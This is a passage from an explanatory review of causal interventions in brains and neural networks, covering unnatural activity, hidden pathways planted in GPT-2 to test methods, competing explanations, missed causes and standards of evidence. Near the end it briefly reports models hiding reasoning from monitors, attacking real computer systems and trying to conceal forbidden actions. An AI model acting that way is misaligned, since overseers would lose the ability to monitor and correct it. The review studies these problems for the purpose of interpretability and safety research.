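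The clean results are also limited. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of false successes that pushed units outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. The test covers only MLP units at the last position in the text, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention. Clamping can also trigger self-repair, which makes the resulting score less exact.

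### Natural and unnatural activity in brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate neurons. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) explain that a population's connections make some patterns of joint activity common and others rare, so natural activity occupies only part of the space of possible patterns. A perturbation can produce activity inside or outside that part. Shenoy and Kao expect electrical or optogenetic stimulation to produce activity outside it unless researchers design the stimulation around the natural patterns.

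A brain–computer interface can test how firmly these patterns constrain an animal. Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together. A monkey that controls a cursor with the sum of their activity can adapt if the researchers reverse the cursor's direction, because it can still raise or lower the sum. If the difference in their activity controls the cursor instead, the monkey can't move it without breaking this pattern.

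In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues compared these two kinds of change in monkeys that moved a cursor with activity in motor cortex. They found the low-dimensional subspace that contained most of the population's shared variation, which they called the intrinsic manifold, and then changed how the activity controlled the cursor. According to *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026), animals appear to learn much more easily when the new control relies on activity within the manifold.

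The experiment changed only the effect of the monkeys' neural activity, so it measured which patterns they could produce themselves. It suggests that stimulation that pushes activity outside the manifold can put neurons into a state the animal would struggle to reach on its own. But the manifold depends on the recording used to find it, as we would expect from Gao's work on simple tasks.

Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, used recordings from sleeping mice to find the manifold of primary visual cortex. They also identified "off-manifold" dimensions, along which activity varied less than expected by chance. When the mice were awake and looked at natural scenes, information about the scenes was concentrated in both the manifold and the off-manifold dimensions, so activity outside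 a measured manifold can be natural.

The same study found that artificial stimulation doesn't always produce unusual patterns in the areas it reaches indirectly. The researchers stimulated motor or somatosensory cortex with light, using the mouse's earlier running speed to set how the stimulation varied over time. The resulting activity in visual cortex was still concentrated in that area's manifold.

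### Stimulating neurons tagged during a memory

Unnatural stimulation of a brain area can also produce fairly natural activity in that same area. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) trained mice to avoid the part of an enclosure where they received shocks. They genetically tagged neurons in the hippocampus that were active during the task, so that light would activate them later. About 15% of cells in the area carried the tag.

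Two weeks later, the researchers put the mice in a similar enclosure where they had never received shocks and stimulated the tagged neurons with light 4 or 10 times a second. Seven mice with neurons tagged during avoidance tended to stay away from the corresponding part of the new enclosure. Six mice with neurons tagged in the safe enclosure did not, nor did four whose tagged neurons could not respond to light.

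Natural memories don't consist of the same neurons firing in step 10 times a second, so the researchers recorded how the stimulation affected the wider population. In anaesthetised mice, 45% of recorded cells followed the rhythm more closely, a far larger share than had been tagged. In awake mice running for food, the effect was much less orderly. Firing increased in 22% of tagged cells and 19% of the others. Neurons that responded to particular places continued to respond to those places, and pairs that tended to fire together before stimulation generally still did so during it, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two periods.

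Jou and colleagues conclude that the network responded with its own stored patterns instead of copying the light pulses, which would explain how such crude stimulation could evoke a specific memory. But the match with natural activity was imperfect. Population activity was less stable during stimulation than before it, and the detailed comparisons left out the first minute, when the direct effect of the light seemed strongest. The recordings were also made while mice ran for food or had their heads fixed in place, not during the avoidance test, so they don't show which patterns accompanied the avoidance.

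The result is still a reason not to judge a perturbation only by what the researcher puts in. In a brain, neurons respond to one another within moments of the stimulation, which can move activity back towards a familiar pattern or, as in the songbirds after silencing, disturb it further. In a language model, later layers receive the altered activity exactly as the researcher set it, and any correction has to happen in those layers.

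### What an unnatural perturbation can reveal

A perturbation doesn't need to be natural to be informative. It depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the system normally does or how it would respond to a disturbance. In the simple model that Shenoy and Kao describe, activity changes according to

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

where *x* is the state of the population, *u* is its input, and *A* and *B* describe how the state and the input affect what happens next. Suppose *A* multiplies activity along one direction by 0.9 at each step and activity along a second direction by 0.2. If natural activity never varies along the second direction, no recording can reveal the 0.2, however long it lasts. A researcher who pushes the activity to 1 along that direction and sees it fall to 0.2 and then 0.04 has learned that the circuit quickly suppresses such activity.

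This kind of experiment can explain why the natural patterns are limited, but it doesn't show that the animal uses the second direction for anything. Farrell and Toyoizumi make a similar argument about atypical perturbations, with lesions as their main example. They discuss an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that compared light-triggered spikes with natural ones. When the spike was light-triggered, a decoder could much more easily use the surrounding neurons' activity to identify which neuron had fired. The network therefore responded differently to light-triggered spikes, even though a single extra spike is a tiny change.

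Farrell and Toyoizumi also suggest that researchers consider the order of patterns as well as the patterns themselves. A pattern that is common at the end of a movement might be unnatural at the beginning, even though it lies within the manifold. They propose distinguishing perturbations that follow the network's usual course of activity from those that depart from it.

### Checks and remedies

For an artificial network, a quick first check is to exchange all the activity at the chosen location. If this has no effect but exchanging only the activity along one direction does, as in GPT-2's MLP, the effect may come from a combination of activity that never occurs naturally.

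Researchers can then compare the altered activity with natural activity that has the feature values the exchange was supposed to produce. They should measure distance across all dimensions, not just the leading principal components, and use the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but a small one doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

The next step is to test whether the departure affects later stages. Grant and colleagues propose finding the altered state's nearest natural neighbours, using PCA to estimate the local shape of natural activity, and isolating the part of the altered state that lies outside that shape. The researcher then adds this part to many other natural states. If the output never changes, the departure is probably harmless. This result calls for caution, because the method's scores for detecting false successes ranged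 from 0.23 to 0.87 in Liu and Chen's evaluation. Liu and Chen's clamping test is a useful addition because it starts from the altered run. Repeating the intervention in new contexts may also expose dormant changes, although nobody can test every context.

Researchers who stimulate brains can't clamp every downstream neuron, but they can record from the stimulated population and its targets and compare both with activity during natural behaviour that has the same outcome. The recordings need to include the first moments of stimulation, before the network settles.

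Another approach is to discourage divergence while searching for the direction. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, a penalty added to the DAS objective. In the example in which a network adds three numbers, one exchange gave a sum of 9 for the first two numbers and left the third at 3. Natural inputs such as 4, 5, 3 and 2, 7, 3 have the same values. The researchers average the activity for such inputs to get a vector *r*꜀, and the penalty for the altered activity *r̂* is

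½|*r̂* − *r*꜀|² − ½cos(*r̂*, *r*꜀)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The penalty is therefore smallest when the altered activity matches the natural average.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the exchanges less accurate. In a small artificial task, a version that used only the penalty and applied it to the subspaces carrying the variables reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Its exchanges also worked better than those of ordinary DAS on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes, though the task was very simple.

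The method requires natural examples with exactly the right values, and the researchers had to generate extra ones for the language model. It also penalises harmless divergence as much as pernicious divergence. And an average of natural states isn't always natural. For example, in the network that outputs A or B, the average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units in the next layer at zero, so the network outputs B.

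Liu and Chen tried penalising unusual activity in later layers instead. In GPT-2, when the planted pathways pushed units outside their usual ranges, the penalty reduced the share of DAS's pronoun successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty could redirect the search to the model's normal mechanism only when DAS had access to the directions that carried the genuine signal. When Liu and Chen kept DAS away from those directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

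## Judging what a successful intervention proves

If intervening on one part of a system changes its behaviour as predicted, and the altered activity is a state the system could have reached by itself, the result shows that the part matters for that behaviour under the tested conditions. It doesn't show what the part does, whether a different explanation would have predicted the same change, or whether other parts also contribute.

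### Causal relevance and causal role

A part is causally relevant if changing it changes behaviour. Its causal role is what it does in the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* sets out five principles for getting from observations to a mechanism, and the difference between relevance and role is the third:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
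2. Distinguish information that the activity carries from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
4. Work out how parts with known roles depend on one another.
5. Check which aspects of the explanation stay the same across conditions and across separately trained networks, and then reconsider what to study.

The paper adds that each of these steps depends on how researchers measure the system. For the first principle, it cites recordings from prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to them. A study of single neurons could have missed how the area organises that information. For the fifth, it cites language-model circuits whose algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though their components changed.

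An example shows why the third principle matters. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and removing one part of the model ruins its performance. That part might carry the subject's number (plural), or it might carry the subject's position (the first noun), which a later component uses to look up the number. Removing the part can't distinguish these roles, because the model needs it in both cases.

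An interchange intervention can distinguish them, but only with the right source sentence. In the table, the part's activity comes from the source sentence, and everything else comes from "The keys near the cabinet".

| Source sentence | Subject in the source | Prediction if the part carries number | Prediction if the part carries position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Near the cabinets, the key" | Second noun, singular | "is" | "is" |
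| "Near the cabinet, the keys" | Second noun, plural | "are" | "is" |
| "The key near the cabinets" | First noun, singular | "is" | "are" |

A researcher who used only sources like "Near the cabinets, the key" could report perfect interchange accuracy for the number hypothesis even if the part carried position. In that case, the model would output "is" because it had looked up the target's second noun, "cabinet", which is singular. Testing the other two sources would distinguish the two hypotheses, as would recording the later component, which should switch from "keys" to "cabinet" only if the part carries position.

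Neuroscientists can't exchange activity this precisely, but they can sometimes tell two possible roles of a brain region apart by stimulating it under different conditions. Darlington and Lisberger suggested that a region involved in tracking moving objects controls how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. Let *a* be the region's activity and *b* the visual signal, which is 3 for rightward motion and −3 for leftward motion. If eye velocity is *a* + *b*, raising *a* from 1 to 2 shifts it rightward in both cases, from 4 to 5 and from −2 to −1. If it is *a* × *b*, the same stimulation speeds up movement in either direction, from 3 to 6 or from −3 to −6. An experiment with only rightward motion couldn't distinguish these hypotheses, because both predict faster rightward movement.

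### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The number and position hypotheses made different predictions because the researcher had fixed which activity to exchange. Distributed alignment search instead learns where to find a variable, so a hypothesis has more ways to pass the test. It usually searches only for linear mappings between activity and variables, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require mappings to be linear. According to the theory, a network implements an algorithm if there is a mapping under which changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same answer.

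Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, this test is empty. Some mapping aligns any algorithm for a task with any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images;
- no two inputs produce the same activity at any layer;
- at every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output;
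- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

If every input produces its own pattern of activity, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from the activity and calculate any variable the hypothesis mentions. After an exchange, it can translate the new combination of variables into whatever activity makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

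Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such mappings, using a small network that receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear mappings, interchange accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that their variables were harder to find there. With a neural network as the mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

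They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about John and Mary and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet flexible mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping was almost perfect from the start.

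The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, and the problem evidently extends beyond the theorem's conditions. But even if a mapping exists, researchers may not be able to find it, and it may not work on new data. In the four-item task, accuracy for a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because even the neural network was too small to learn the right mapping. With the language models, mappings failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

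Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to show a similar weakness in probes, which can memorise labels instead of revealing what the activity contains. Intervening on the network has the same weakness if the mapping that guides the intervention can learn the task.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can pass the standard tests. They trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, so that they could check every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first that worked.

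They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, then listed every consistent way to label each circuit's units as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that behaved like its variables in every interchange intervention.

One network with two hidden layers of three units each contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second search tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tested either algorithm alone could have concluded that the network implemented it.

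As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These counts overstate the problem in some respects. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the one the intact network uses. The networks also received only four different inputs, apart from random noise, so a wrong explanation had few chances to fail. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer representations can support many tasks than just one.

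More than one explanation can still fit a larger network trained on more complex data. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that small networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Whether sparse autoencoders find the right features

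A sparse autoencoder can also describe the same activity in more than one way. Suppose a network's activity is (1, 0) for a red circle, (0, 1) for a blue square and (1, 1) for a red square. An autoencoder could learn one direction for red and another for square, and use both for the red square. Or it could learn a third direction, for red squares, and use only that one for the red square. Both versions reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the reconstruction can't show whether the network represents "red square" as one feature or two.

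*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence from real models that autoencoders can divide the same activity into features in more than one way. In one cited study, by Gerasimov and colleagues, individual features differed between independently trained autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A claim about a subspace may therefore be safer than a claim about a single feature within it.

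A convincing description of a feature is not conclusive evidence. Researchers often score a description by how well it predicts when the feature will be active, but Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which such scores could be high even for random structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems with probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods, all of which can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

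The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found voxels that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. If researchers test 1,000 voxels and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, they should expect about 50 false positives. The paper recommends treating an explanation like any other statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

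In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether researchers need a learned set of features. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data.

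If this is true of most networks, researchers won't have to choose between rival decompositions, because the neurons are a fixed part of the network. They may still have to choose between rival accounts of what each neuron does, since the thousands of labellings in the XOR network all applied to individual neurons.

### Responses to competing explanations

One response is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear mappings when there is reason to expect a linear representation. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the linear mapping roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as it should if the mapping reflects what the model has learned. But they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear mapping was sometimes more accurate than the model itself. Without a reason to expect linearity, researchers have to balance the mapping's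 accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so.

Making the test harder also helps. Testing on new names exposed the flexible mappings, and repeating the search on an untrained network would have done so too. If a method finds the same algorithm in an untrained network, finding it in the trained one is weak evidence that training produced it. Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of test, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.

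Researchers can also accept several descriptions of the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network are equally good for predicting and controlling it, an engineer may not need to choose between them. But the accounts may agree only on the interventions tried so far, as the number and position hypotheses did for one source sentence.

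Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to report such results. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, a set of experiments leaves researchers with a group of explanations that they can't tell apart using those experiments alone. They can claim whatever those explanations have in common and list the interventions that might separate them. This seems the safest approach, because the strength of the claim depends on the tests and not on which explanation the researchers thought of first.

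### Causes that an experiment misses

An explanation can be correct and still leave out other causes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, regression and clustering, all of which favour features that account for a lot of variance. A successful intervention confirms that the chosen feature matters but doesn't test the features those tools missed. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that are easiest to detect, especially if they are also the easiest to interpret.

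A strong intervention can mislead by overwhelming other causes. Suppose a network answers "yes" when *a* + *b* is above 0. On most inputs, *a* is −1 or 1 and *b* is −2 or 2, so *b* alone decides the answer. On rare inputs, *a* reaches −10 or 10. Setting *a* to 10 always produces "yes", and setting it to −10 always produces "no". Both values occur naturally, so they might pass a check for unnatural activity. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude that *a* normally controls the answer, because exchanging *a* between ordinary inputs would never change it.

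Lampinen and colleagues connect this problem to causal preemption, in which one cause prevents another from having its effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Stopping either child alone would not save the bottle, because the other's rock would still break it.

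Self-repair in language models can hide causes. The repair is usually partial, so ablating a main attention head still has some effect, but a backup head may matter only once the main head is gone. A search that tests components one at a time in an otherwise intact network will therefore tend to find the main head and miss its backup.

Two causes can also act at the same time, as in the earlier example where a later stage outputs the larger of two activities, and then removing either one alone has no effect. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated such exact redundancy in a large language model. In these models, contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But some kinds of feature may be more redundant than others, and if so, the causes that interventions miss would not be a random sample.

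Mueller recommends adding activity as well as removing it, since adding it can reveal a redundant cause that removal would miss. Researchers can also ablate the parts they have already found and search again. More varied inputs can help distinguish neurons with similar effects. A neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries, but their effects would differ on a wider set.

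Some parts matter only because they affect other parts. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. The last event in a causal chain doesn't always depend on the first, so a search for parts that change the final output can miss earlier steps.

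Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not show what activated it. Mueller searched again, this time for anything that changed the feature's activity rather than the model's answer. This search revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also revealed a feature for numbered citations, which probably reflected the choice of text more than the task. A search that includes every local influence soon becomes too large to understand.

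### Why a full description of behaviour would help

A complete description of a system's behaviour can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, as with the network that output an easy and a hard feature. With such a description, researchers could hold the known causes fixed and see what behaviour still varied.

Only very simple systems allow this. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 words. Most would be nonsense, but no test could cover even the sensible ones. An animal's behaviour is also hard to list, because it depends on the animal's past and surroundings, and a laboratory task shows only a small part of what its brain can do. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing across many varied settings, with systematic changes that might engage different mechanisms.

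Even a complete description of a system's behaviour would not always identify the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues knew the correct output for every combination of inputs to their XOR networks, but thousands of explanations fitted. Describing behaviour more fully can reveal that a cause is missing from an explanation, but choosing between explanations of the same behaviour requires evidence from inside the system.

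### Standards in practice

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to decide exactly what quantity to estimate before choosing a method. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, in which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The lowest rung concerns association, the middle rung concerns the effects of interventions, and the highest concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

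A comparison of common methods shows that claims often go further than the evidence. Researchers may present autoencoder features as the model's true concepts when the evidence shows only that a sparse set of directions reconstructs its activity. They may also describe a circuit as the key cause of a behaviour after showing only that ablating it changes the behaviour on the prompts they tested.

Claims about a particular case are especially hard to prove. Suppose a model helps with a harmful request, and an investigator claims that it would have refused if it had recognised the harm. The investigator can rerun the same prompt with altered activity, which would be impossible with an animal. But a refusal supports the claim only if the altered activity matches what the model would have produced had it recognised the harm, and this match is difficult to establish.

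Shared benchmarks, such as the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), make methods easier to compare. But a high score would not by itself rule out other explanations, since every explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted passed its test perfectly.

Some leading teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that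 describes models at other levels of abstraction.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read internal activity might catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Another reason is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

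Monitoring a model and investigating an incident need different evidence. A monitor can be useful without a unique or complete explanation, as long as it reliably detects the problem in new situations. Explaining why a model took a particular action requires a counterfactual claim, which is on the highest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The change of priorities therefore lowers the standard of explanation for monitoring, but not for finding the cause of an incident.

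### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activity carries information about a feature | A decoder predicts the feature on held-out inputs and clearly beats a control | Whether the system uses the information |
| The system uses the information | Changing the information, while keeping activity natural, changes behaviour as predicted | What the part does with it |
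| The part has a particular role | An intervention for which rival roles predict different results | How the part works with others |
| Several parts form a particular mechanism | Separate and joint interventions, with recordings of the steps in between | Whether another mechanism fits equally well |
| No rival explanation fits | Rivals fail the same tests, with stated limits on the mapping, and the method finds no such mechanism in an untrained network | Rivals that nobody has proposed |
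| No other cause contributes | Known causes account for behaviour across varied inputs, and further searches by adding and removing activity find nothing | Behaviour that nobody has tested |
| The explanation applies to new inputs | Successful predictions for inputs and contexts unlike those used to find it | Inputs that differ even more |
| A different internal state would have changed one particular output | The same run repeated with only that state changed, and evidence that the change matches the proposed cause | Whether the same is true of other inputs |
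| A monitor will detect a problem | Few misses and few false alarms on new, realistic cases | Why the problem occurs, and whether new forms of it will escape detection |
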